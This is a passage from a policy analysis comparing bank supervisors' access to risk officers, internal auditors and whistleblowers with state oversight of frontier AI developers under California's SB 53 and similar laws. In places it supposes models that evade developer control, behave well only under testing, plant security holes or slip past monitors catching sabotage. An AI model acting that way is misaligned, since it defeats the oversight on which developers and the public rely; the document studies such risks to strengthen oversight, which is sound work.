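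The attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI come closest to a bank supervisor's contact with directors. They reportedly provide for meetings with the nonprofit's board twice a year and with senior staff four times a year. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The agreements cover only OpenAI, and exist because it began as a charity and needed to restructure. Officials who meet its directors without first reading the board's papers will depend heavily on what the directors choose to mention.

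## Access to risk officers, internal auditors and their reports

Directors know mostly what managers tell them, so bank supervisors also question the people who write and check the risk reports, most usefully the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit. Both work for the bank, and the OCC's handbook for examiners classes them as senior management, so a supervisor can rely on them only if the bank can't easily punish them for being frank.

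### How bank rules protect risk officers and auditors

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that writes international standards, covers these posts in two guidelines. Under its *Corporate governance* (2026), a chief risk officer should not run any business that earns revenue or hold a second post such as chief financial officer. The officer reports directly to the board or its risk committee and can meet them without executives present. The board or the committee also approves the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. A bank that removes its chief risk officer should announce this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

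The guideline also covers the conflict that arises when a chief risk officer sits on the committee that approves large loans. An officer who has approved a loan may find it awkward to criticise it later, so some banks let the officer veto loans but not approve them.

The second guideline, the Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), gives internal auditors access to all of a bank's records, including the minutes of every decision-making body. Auditors should not design or operate the controls they check, and anyone who joins them from another department must wait before auditing that department. The head of internal audit should tell the board about any significant disagreement between the risk managers and senior management over how much risk the bank is running, if the risk managers have not already done so.

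Bank supervisors should meet internal auditors periodically to discuss the auditors' findings and plans, and decide each time whether senior managers should attend. The bank should promptly tell the supervisor when it appoints a head of internal audit, and when one leaves and why. The Basel Committee suggests that supervisors consider meeting the former head to discuss the departure. The former head could be unusually candid, since the bank has less power over someone who has left.

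The Basel Committee says only that supervisors may request internal audit reports "from time to time". The Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB, 2018) requires banks to submit every new internal audit report at least two weeks before each regular supervisory meeting, so its supervisors receive reports without having to know they exist.

The Basel guidelines are not law, and the committee's programme for monitoring whether countries adopt its standards does not cover them. Banks must follow national rules, which vary. One US federal regulation requires the chief risk officers of certain savings and loan holding companies to report to both the risk committee and the chief executive. This gives them access to the board, but they still answer to an executive whose decisions they may need to criticise. Under another federal regulation, the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other financial institutions,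 may remove their internal auditor only with the audit committee's approval.

The OCC began setting higher governance expectations for large banks in 2010 and turned them into formal guidelines in 2014, according to its *Bulletin 2025-51* (2025). The guidelines, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), follow the three lines model. They require risk managers to tell the board or its risk committee about significant cases in which their assessment of a risk differs from the chief executive's. Such a report may be one of the most valuable papers in the bank for an examiner, because it records a disagreement that managers might have preferred to settle quietly.

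In December 2025, the OCC proposed raising the general threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets. This would cut the number of organisations covered from 31 to five, according to Mondaq's *OCC proposes higher threshold for applying heightened standards*. The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank it judged highly complex or unusually risky.

### How a supervisor uses an internal audit report

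Internal audit reports save supervisors a lot of work, but only if the auditors are good. The Basel Committee therefore wants supervisors to regularly assess the audit team's standing in the bank, skills, pay and scope of work. Supervisors use this assessment to decide how much use to make of the team's reports.

Suppose a bank's auditors report that its traders stay within their risk limits. A supervisor would first ask whether any of the auditors recently worked on the trading desk, and whether anyone there influences their pay. The supervisor would then request some of the working papers (the auditors' notes, samples and test results). These might show whether the auditors checked 50 trading days chosen at random or five chosen by the head of the desk.

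If an internal audit is sound, the supervisor can accept its conclusion and spend the time on something else. Otherwise, examiners have to test the trades themselves and also record the weak audit as a finding. The Basel Committee says a supervisor that judges an audit function inadequate should require the board to write a plan for repairing it, and should then monitor the repair.

Supervisors should remain free to challenge internal auditors' work even after a favourable assessment, and directors should not assume that their auditors are good merely because the supervisor has found no fault with them. Otherwise the directors could be relying on the supervisor while the supervisor relies on the auditors. This risk has probably grown in the United States since the Federal Reserve told its examiners to let internal auditors confirm, in most cases, that a bank has fixed a problem.

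### The nearest equivalents at AI developers

AI developers have staff who do parts of the jobs of risk officers and internal auditors, but the published rules make them less independent than the Basel Committee wants their counterparts at banks to be.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group brings together people from across the company to review evidence about dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, the group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. A bank's risk managers similarly advise more than they decide. Schuett, writing in 2024, was unsure whether the group would serve as a central risk function, because OpenAI's framework at the time covered only catastrophic risks. He said Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council was mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethical principles.

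Anthropic's responsible scaling officer looks more like a chief risk officer. Under the company's October 2024 policy, the officer oversaw its implementation, received anonymous reports from staff about breaches, and had to notify the board of serious ones. But that month Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A bank that followed the Basel guidelines would avoid this kind of double role. The officer also approved models jointly with the chief executive, which creates the same problem as having a chief risk officer approve loans.

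Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which Schuett describes as responsible for showing how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail. The team and METR both reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The team's work is close to an internal auditor's, although a team that is allowed to criticise may still lack an auditor's protected route to the board.

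Schuett found no sign in 2024 that AI developers had internal audit functions, and it is unclear whether any developer now has internal auditors who check how it manages catastrophic risk. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that the checks developers commission extend to company-wide governance or to whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. The paper also describes internal audit as standard at publicly listed companies, so Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, very probably have internal auditors. A supervisor would need to know whether those auditors examine AI safety or only matters such as accounts and computer security.

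### The case for internal audit in AI

Schuett argues that internal auditors could find weaknesses in a developer's safety tests that the people running them would miss or ignore. For example, a developer might never test for some dangerous capability, or its tests might predict little about how a model behaves outside the laboratory. The researchers who run the tests often built the model and want to release it, so they may play down worrying results. Some future models might behave well only while researchers are testing them.

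Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. A framework may require the company to pause work when its safeguards are inadequate, but a pause is very expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether those people really considered whether the safeguards were adequate.

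Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. He acknowledges that auditors slow decisions down and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence their auditors. Few people know both auditing and AI, and nobody has yet developed a method for auditing frontier AI. He still thinks the benefits outweigh these problems, but says governments should not rely on developers to set up internal audit voluntarily.

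His article leaves open what the auditors would do from day to day. Gomez and colleagues, from the AI governance programme at Arcadia Impact, try to answer this by drawing on auditing standards and other industries. They haven't tested their suggestions at a developer, so their comparisons of cost and disruption are informed judgments.

Auditors could examine an AI developer's models, the systems surrounding them, or its governance. Model audits test a model's behaviour and safeguards. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts and go out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems check access controls, monitoring and protection against model theft. Governance audits check whether the right people make decisions with the right information. They are the cheapest and stay valid the longest, but they can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach,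 for example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures, yet it left known security holes unpatched.

Audit timing is a harder problem for AI developers than for banks. Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year, whereas major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. They suggest quicker reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Even these could take up to half the time between major releases. They also suggest continuous automated checks, though someone would then have to audit the automated system.

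Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent in-house head of internal audit who can bring in outside specialists. Employees could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's secure systems, while the outsiders would add expertise and credibility. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice have some reason to consider this arrangement. They must assign responsibility for checking that their management of systemic risk is adequate, and report the results to the board or a similar body, but they can choose how to organise the work.

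Gomez and colleagues write mainly for developers, but their proposal would also help supervisors. Officials who want to know whether a developer's model weights are secure could inspect the systems themselves, but that might create a new security risk. They could instead read the internal auditors' report and check some of the auditors' working papers at the company's offices. They would learn less than from a full inspection, but they could cover more controls with a small staff and would not need copies of the most dangerous material.

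### Staff who come forward

Without regular meetings between officials and risk staff, a regulator may learn of a problem only if an employee decides to report it. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees who make such reports if their work at an AI developer involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law does not cover contractors, or engineers in unrelated jobs who see something alarming. Those engineers would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations.

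Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's requirements, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The developer can't forbid such reports in a contract or retaliate against employees who make them. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors about the reports at least once a quarter.

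The public can't obtain employees' reports to the state through records requests. According to CalMatters, the state may share reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. This confidentiality may reassure nervous employees, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials acted on a warning.

The EU protects a wider range of people. In November 2025, the AI Office opened a channel through which people with a professional link to an AI developer can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. It covers contractors, former employees, job applicants and shareholders as well as current staff, if they learned of the breach through their work and had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. Member states put the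 directive into effect through their own employment laws, so it may offer little protection to a safety researcher working for a US company in San Francisco.

New York amended its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, largely to match California's wording, but does not appear to have copied California's whistleblower provisions. Risk staff in New York would have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects current and former employees, and many independent contractors, who report activity that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body. New York's general law covers more kinds of worker than California's AI-specific law, but it does not require AI developers to provide an anonymous channel or tell their directors about reports.

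### Asking staff or waiting for them

Whistleblowers must conclude that something is seriously wrong and then decide to risk their careers over it. Schuett notes that insiders often stay silent out of loyalty or fear of retaliation. Answering a supervisor's question is easier, because the employee doesn't have to accuse anybody and has a good reason to be talking to the supervisor.

Suppose a safety researcher thinks her company tested a new internal model too briefly, but has no firm evidence that the model is dangerous. SB 53 might not protect her if she took this concern to the attorney general, and she may not think it worth reporting. A supervisor who met her every few months could ask which tests she would have liked to run and why they didn't happen. The supervisor could then ask her manager the same questions.

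Regular meetings also have weaknesses. Officials need to know enough about AI to ask good questions, and company lawyers can prepare staff to give careful answers. Meeting in private protects staff less when the safety team is small, because managers may easily guess who told the supervisor about a problem. Whistleblowers can reveal things that no official would have thought to ask about, including deliberate attempts to mislead the supervisor.

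The Basel Committee wants supervisors to stay in regular contact with banks' risk officers and auditors, and wants bank employees to be able to take serious concerns to the supervisor without reprisal. Banks need both arrangements, and an employee's warning is more useful to an official who already has access to the bank's documents and staff. A bank supervisor who hears that managers ignored an audit finding can request the audit report and question its author the same week. If California's attorney general heard the same about an AI developer, they would probably have to open an investigation first.

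## What research and bank failures show about supervisory access

Reading banks' papers and questioning their staff is expensive. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) puts the Federal Reserve's spending on supervision at $1.84 billion in 2019. It is hard to tell whether this spending makes banks safer, because supervisors spend the most time on banks that already worry them. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly supervised banks would therefore make supervision look harmful. The best studies look for banks that received more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their own health.

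### Banks that receive extra attention

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that similar banks can get different amounts of supervisory attention because of the Federal Reserve district they are in. The Federal Reserve supervises banks' parent companies through twelve districts, whose boundaries have not moved since the 1910s. Supervisors in each district pay special attention to its largest banks. A bank that ranks fourth by size in a district of small banks therefore gets more attention than a similar bank that ranks tenth in a district of big ones.

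For the years 1991 to 2014, Hirtle and colleagues matched each top-ranked bank with two similar banks from other districts that were not near the top. Supervisors' time records, available from 2006, show that the top-ranked banks received roughly twice as many hours of supervision. Their share of bad loans was 15 to 25% lower, although the simplest version of this comparison is only weakly significant. Their earnings were about 40% less volatile. The gap widened in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. The top-ranked banks did not grow more slowly or earn less.

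The matching left out the very largest banks because no bank of similar size had a low rank anywhere. The results therefore provide little evidence about the banks with the big dedicated teams described earlier. Failures were too rare to study directly. The top banks in a district might also differ from their matches in ways the data don't capture, such as the value of their local business.

Hirtle and colleagues can't tell which supervisory activities made the difference. They suggest that closer supervision gives a bank's own risk managers more influence in arguments with the people who bring in revenue. If so, meeting risk staff would be useful partly because it strengthens their position inside the bank, regardless of what the supervisor learns.

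### A district that lost its supervisors

The most dramatic evidence comes from savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mostly made home loans. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In 1983 the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly for better transport links. The relocation packages were poor, and 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision division resigned, leaving two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts.

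*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compares federally chartered thrifts in this district with thrifts elsewhere under the same rules. The thrifts that had lost their supervisors moved into riskier property lending. The share of their assets in these loans rose by about 3.5 percentage points more than at other thrifts on average, and by over 7 points more by the end of 1985. They also grew 15 to 21% faster. Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change, so the local economy is an unlikely explanation.

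In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of examinations. The thrifts stopped building up extra risk when the visiting staff arrived, even though those staff had no previous knowledge of them. Findings from the examinations contributed to more than 500 criminal referrals. Long familiarity with a firm may therefore matter less than having enough people with the power to look at its records and act on what they find.

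Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the gap in supervision caused about 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. They reached this rough figure by estimating how much each type of risk raised the odds of failure in other districts, then applying the results to the extra risk that the unsupervised thrifts had taken.

The thrifts' own reports showed little sign of the problem. Their core capital fell by about one percentage point relative to other thrifts, but their reported capital ratios rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points because they counted items such as goodwill and deferred losses as capital. An official who read only the reported ratios would have thought the thrifts were becoming safer.

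The study probably overstates the effect of a modest cut in supervision. Supervision in the district almost vanished, just after Congress had let thrifts into markets that most of their managers didn't understand. Kandrac and Schlusche also mention an earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues that found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient they were.

### Strict and lenient examiners

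More access would help little if examiners did nothing with what they learned. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used confidential records of all US commercial bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 to study what supervisors knew about banks that later failed. Supervisors' ratings strongly predicted failure within a year. As failure approached, examinations became more than twice as frequent and more than twice as long. Over 80% of failed banks had faced public enforcement action, compared with 35% of other banks.

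Examiners also corrected the banks' figures. Banks were much more likely to revise a financial statement just after an examination, especially if they were in trouble. These revisions account for up to half of the fall in some failing banks' capital over their last five years. Correia and colleagues also cite research from Italy, where banks reclassified more loans as bad after unexpected examinations. Much of the seemingly hard data about a bank therefore exists only because an examiner checked an earlier version.

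Correia and colleagues tested whether strictness itself matters by studying banks where federal and state examiners take turns. Federal examiners tend to give the same bank lower ratings than state examiners do. Some of these banks happened to get a federal examiner early in the 2008 financial crisis, which affected how strictly they were supervised for the rest of it.

These banks admitted more losses and paid lower dividends. They were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, when the average chance of failure was only 3.4%. Correia and colleagues argue that this was because strict supervisors closed banks that lenient ones would have allowed to keep losing money. The banks that failed closed about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund less.

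Strict supervision mainly harmed borrowers. Strictly supervised banks cut every type of lending, including business loans, which had lower default rates in the crisis. They also cut jobs and branches. Some of the lost loans, but probably not all, would only have propped up failing customers. Correia and colleagues describe other research which found that lending rose when stricter supervision led thrifts to improve their management, so the harm may depend on whether supervisors get stricter during a crisis.

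Some newer work finds benefits only in certain conditions. Cuadros-Solas, Chiarella and colleagues (2026), in *Cyberattacks, Banking Stability and the Value of Supervisory Strictness*, link stricter supervision after cyberattacks to greater stability at banks in times of distress. They find no similar effect in the 2008 or COVID-19 crises. They expected this, because cybersecurity was not yet a priority for regulators in 2008 and the pandemic had nothing to do with the banks' underlying health. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that strictness always helps.

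### Separating access from everything else

These studies measure supervision as a whole, including documents, meetings, threats and penalties, so they can't show what access to board papers would achieve on its own or how well supervision would work without it.

Researchers can sometimes isolate the effect of banks' reporting requirements. Bisetti (2023), for example, uses a size threshold below which banks' parent companies are exempt from most reporting to the Federal Reserve. No comparable threshold determines whether supervisors have access to minutes or risk officers, which may be why nobody seems to have measured the effect of that access alone.

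In the closest study, Beyhaghi and colleagues looked at 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. They predicted the supervisor's confidential rating in each examination from the company's previous rating, its accounts and market data. The predictions explained 70 to 80% of the variation in ratings. The rest must come from examiners' private information, their judgment, or both.

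Examiners' ratings differed more from the prediction when examiners could learn more. The gap was 0.027 of a rating grade larger when they worked on site, where they could interview managers and see detailed records, and 0.033 of a grade smaller when their office was more than 50 miles away. Both effects are small, at 12% and 15% of the average gap. The on-site effect was concentrated among companies whose shares did not trade publicly, about which outsiders knew least.

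A rating that differs from a prediction is not necessarily more accurate, since an examiner who spends a week with the managers might adopt their opinions. But the prediction used the previous rating, which already contained private information from earlier examinations, so the method may understate how much examiners know that the public doesn't.

The ratings affected how the companies behaved. A rating one grade harsher than predicted led a company to shrink its assets by 5.9% and hold slightly more capital. An unexpectedly lenient rating tended to precede a small rise in bad loans. Some examiners were also consistently tougher than others, so two companies in the same condition could receive different ratings.

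### When supervisors could see the papers and still failed

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after a massive run. Both of its main supervisors, the Federal Reserve and California's banking regulator, already had the right to read its internal papers and question its staff. A former bank examiner wrote in a review for the libertarian Cato Institute that they were still "blindsided". In late February, the FDIC had not included the bank among its problem banks.

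The review discusses *Private Finance, Public Power*, a history of bank supervision by Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta. In their account, supervisors "did not fully appreciate the extent of the vulnerabilities" as the bank grew larger and more complex. If so, the failure was mainly in interpreting and weighing information, and more access would not have helped much unless it had brought in someone who read the same facts differently.

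Silicon Valley Bank's failure was unusual in two ways. Correia and colleagues show that supervisors foresee most bank failures. Supervisors also usually choose when to close a bank, almost always on a Friday, and sudden withdrawals very rarely force them to. The usual process of issuing findings and waiting for the bank to fix the problems is far too slow if depositors leave within days.

Examiners may also have become too relaxed. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that ratings across the industry were most lenient during the 2008 crisis, toughest in 2014, and lenient again before the 2023 failures. These averages can't show what happened at any one bank, but they fit a familiar pattern in which supervisors become stricter after a disaster and relax as memories of it fade.

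Thrift supervision before the 1986 reforms had a different defect. Examiners from a federal board in Washington read the thrifts' books, but separate supervisors at the regional banks decided what to do about any problems. Examiners could not judge what a thrift's assets were worth or demand that it write down a bad loan. According to Kandrac and Schlusche, the two groups also communicated poorly and were sometimes hostile to each other.

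After the move to Dallas, far fewer examiners than supervisors left, although the examiners carried out fewer examinations. The thrifts still took more risk. A government that gave one agency the right to read AI developers' papers and another the power to act on them could easily repeat this separation of examiners from supervisors.

### Regulatory capture

Supervisors may also see a problem and still go easy on the company. Regulatory capture originally meant that regulators protected established firms from competition, but the term now covers any behaviour by regulators that favours the firms they oversee over the public. Material capture works through personal gain, such as the hope of a well-paid job at a bank. Cultural capture is subtler, and happens when supervisors who spend years among bankers come to share their assumptions.

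Supervision is more exposed to capture than most kinds of regulation because supervisors have a lot of discretion and use it in secret. Journalists and rival firms cannot question a lenient decision made in a confidential meeting.

Insiders occasionally disclose supervisors' discussions. In *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025), a Brookings conference transcript, Conti-Brown recalls a whistleblower at the New York Fed who exposed "quite cozy" discussions about Goldman Sachs. At the hearings that followed, Senator Warren said supervisors should be police officers on the beat. William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, compared them to fire wardens, who put out the fire before asking who started it. Conti-Brown thinks neither view can be shown to be right, and that supervisors have to choose between them. A supervisor acting as a fire warden needs the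 bank's cooperation, so some friendliness may be part of the job.

One scandal doesn't show how common capture is, and the statistics are ambiguous. State examiners are more lenient than federal ones, possibly because they are closer to local bankers or because they worry more about local borrowers. Research described by Beyhaghi and colleagues found that when supervisory offices closed, the greater distance weakened oversight and banks took more risk, which suggests that close contact isn't mostly harmful.

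Pressure to be lenient can also come from politicians. According to the Cato Institute review, President Herbert Hoover told the head of the OCC during the Great Depression not to "rock the boat" or allow more bank failures. The review argues that insolvent banks stayed open and lost more money. An AI supervisor could face similar pressure from a government that sees its leading developers as national champions, even if the supervisor's staff were completely independent of the companies.

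Wills lists several remedies for capture that bank and nuclear regulators use. They include:

- moving supervisors to a different firm at least every five years
- doing more of the work away from the firm's offices
- making supervisors wait several years before they can work for a firm they have supervised
- examining the same issue at several firms at once
- giving more than one agency responsibility for each firm
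- having outsiders review the supervisors' work, or a colleague argue against their conclusions

Some of these remedies reduce what supervisors can learn. Examiners may be more independent when they work away from a bank's offices, but they seem to learn more when they are nearby and on site. Rotation has a similar drawback. The measured effects of distance are small, so the loss of information may be acceptable, particularly at companies the public already knows a lot about.

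The evidence for review by a second team is better. The examiners who arrived from other districts in 1986 had no ties to the local thrifts, and they quickly found problems that two overstretched supervisors had missed or had no time to pursue. When federal and state examiners alternate, the stricter team can also correct the more lenient one. But banks learn the schedule, and research by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that some put off fixing problems until the stricter team is due. Unannounced reviews would make such delays harder.

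### Which findings carry over to AI developers

The thrift study's main lesson probably applies to AI. Thrifts took more risk when nobody was checking on them, even though the rules were the same and they still had to file reports. AI developers also have commercial reasons to move quickly, and a law that requires them to have a safety framework does little to show whether they follow it.

The misleading capital ratios are an even closer parallel. Developers choose much of what goes into an internal-use summary, so a summary could become more reassuring while the evidence behind it got worse. Thrifts did this with capital ratios even though those were legally defined, and it should be easier to do with a written judgment about whether a model might deceive its users.

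Access is also likely to be most useful when the public knows little. Bank examiners added most to what outsiders already knew when they examined companies with no publicly traded shares. A model used only by its developer is similar in that outsiders know little about it. This is only an analogy, but it suggests a small AI supervisor should spend more of its time on internal models than on those already on sale.

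Bank supervisors' success in predicting failures carries over to AI much less well. Bank supervisors have seen many banks fail and know roughly what a failing bank looks like. They can also usually check a bank's equity, the value of its assets minus its debts. Correia and colleagues say in the revised summary of their paper that supervisors typically base decisions to close banks on this figure. AI supervisors have no equivalent figure for how dangerous a model is, and no long record of catastrophes to check their judgment against.

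Disagreements between examiners would therefore be harder to settle. Bank examiners differ in toughness even though they share a rating scale and detailed manuals. Two AI supervisors could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model was safe to use. A developer could then reasonably complain that its treatment depended on who examined it.

AI supervisors could still do something like what examiners do with a bank's accounts. If test logs contradicted a developer's risk assessment, the supervisor could require a corrected version. The supervisor wouldn't need an agreed measure of danger, because it would only compare the developer's claims with the developer's own records. Over time, the corrections would show which kinds of claim tend to be wrong.

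The effects on banks came from supervisors who could act on what they read. Poor ratings restrict what a bank can do, and supervisors can ultimately close it. Officials who had access to an AI developer's papers but no such powers might change its behaviour much less. Their questions alone might have some effect, if Hirtle and colleagues are right that supervision strengthens a company's own risk managers, but nobody has tested the effect of questions separately from that of supervisors' powers.

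The drawbacks are just as uncertain. Strict supervision in a crisis reduced bank lending, and in AI it might similarly delay a useful model or safety research that depends on it. There are far too few frontier developers to measure this by repeating the bank studies, which compared hundreds or thousands of firms. An AI supervisor could at least write down its predictions about each developer and check them later, which would give some evidence of whether its access was improving its judgment.

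## Risk assessments that California, New York and Illinois require developers to file

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to tell state officials about the risks of models they use internally. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have to file only a summary of their own risk assessments, which is the second of the six levels of access described earlier. None of the three laws gives officials a bank examiner's power to demand the papers behind the summary.

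### Which companies and risks the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the key terms, and New York and Illinois largely copied its definitions. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. It is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

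Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and file internal-use summaries. A start-up with rich investors but few sales could train one of the world's most capable models and use it in-house for a year or more without filing a summary, although it would still have to report serious incidents. Affiliates' revenue counts towards a developer's size, so a big company can't avoid the law by putting its models in a small subsidiary. The California Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes.

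The summaries cover catastrophic risk, which means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
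- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that anyone could easily find elsewhere.

This leaves out much of what a supervisor would want to know about an internal model. Suppose a coding model plants security holes in its developer's software. If the developer judges that the holes are very unlikely to lead to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, it may not have to mention them. A bank examiner who found an employee doing the same thing would treat it as a serious failure of the bank's controls, even if the loss so far was small.

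### What an internal-use summary has to contain

SB 53 covers the content of these summaries in one sentence, which requires large developers to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models.

The law doesn't define "summary" or set a minimum length. When a large developer releases a model, its public report must summarise the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps taken under the company's framework, but these requirements don't apply to the internal-use summaries. A single page giving the company's conclusion and a few reasons might be enough.

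"Any assessment" probably means every assessment the developer has made, so it can't file only the reassuring ones. But the phrase does not clearly oblige a developer to assess anything, and one that had made no assessments would seem to have nothing to summarise. It is also unclear how formal an assessment has to be. A signed report from the safety team surely counts, but an unfinished test or an engineer's message raising a concern may not.

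SB 53 doesn't define "internal use" either, though it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Internal use presumably means use by the company's own staff and AI agents, and may or may not include use by contractors and sister companies. The duty applies to all of a developer's frontier models, so a company that sells a model must also cover the risks of using it in-house. This fits the broad definition of internal deployment better than the narrow one that Kwon and Casper prefer.

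Developers must file every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate to Cal OES in writing. Cal OES does not have to agree to the schedule. Even with quarterly filing, a company could put a new model into wide use the day after sending a summary, and officials might not hear about it for almost three months. If major models come out about every 110 days, the company could be close to replacing it by then.

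### What a developer could leave out

The invented company from the section on board papers wants to give all its engineers a model that can start training runs without a person's approval. Suppose its safety team reports in an 80-page assessment that the monitoring system missed one in ten planted sabotage attempts, that the team ran out of time for some of its tests, and that the head of safety asked for a month's delay and did not get it.

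The company's summary might state that the company assessed the risk of the model evading control, judged it to be low, and monitors what the model does. SB 53 does not expressly require the summary to include the test results, the unfinished tests, the argument about the delay, the number of people using the model or the model's permissions.

The main limit on such omissions is a ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The ban is not limited to published documents, so it should also cover confidential summaries. A claim that the monitoring reliably caught sabotage would probably break the law. It is less clear whether leaving out the missed attempts would, because the company could use SB 53's defence that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

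Officials would have to compare the summary with the full assessment to settle the argument, but they have only the summary. SB 53 does not require developers to keep the full assessment. Developers must keep for five years any information they redact from published documents, but this rule doesn't cover the documents on which a confidential filing is based.

### How the published framework narrows the gap

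A large developer must also comply with the safety framework it publishes. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally".

These duties make it harder for a developer to avoid filing by not assessing risks. If its framework promises an assessment before wide internal use, the developer must carry one out and then summarise it for Cal OES. If it skips the assessment, it breaches its framework and the state can seek a penalty.

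The weakness is that each company decides how much to promise. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. In its framework, a company could promise to assess internal models "where appropriate", which would be hard to breach. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would notice such a change much more easily than a failure to follow the framework.

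An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish risk assessments of internal models, but according to the committee, lawmakers replaced this with confidential summaries to meet opponents' concerns. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Officials may not have lost much from the switch to confidential filing, since a company can be franker in private. But independent researchers lost the chance to check the company's reasoning, and SB 53 doesn't assign any official to check it.

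A stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set auditing standards, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### Filing and incident reports in California

Developers send their summaries through a secure online portal, which also takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that links to the portal, repeats the legal duty to file summaries but doesn't explain what they should contain. The form behind the link may ask for more detail.

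SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers send, but not the summaries. Cal OES may also pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law does not mention passing on summaries, and it lets only "personnel with a specific need to know" see them. This could hinder enforcement, because only the attorney general can sue a developer for a penalty. The attorney general's lawyers might count as needing to know, but the law should have said whether they do.

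Incident reports have firmer deadlines. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The portal's incident form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use.

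SB 53 will require developers to report few incidents to the state. A loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The same applies to the theft of a model's weights, even if the model is unreleased. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but by then it is too late to prevent that harm.

The remaining category is the most useful for internal models because it doesn't require an injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A developer might therefore have to decide whether an alarming result came from the test or showed how the model would behave in ordinary work, and officials would hear about it only in the second case.

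Developers can be penalised for failing to file a document that complies with the law, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement or breaching their own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so this is at most 0.2% of their revenue. The bad publicity from a lawsuit might worry a company more than the penalty.

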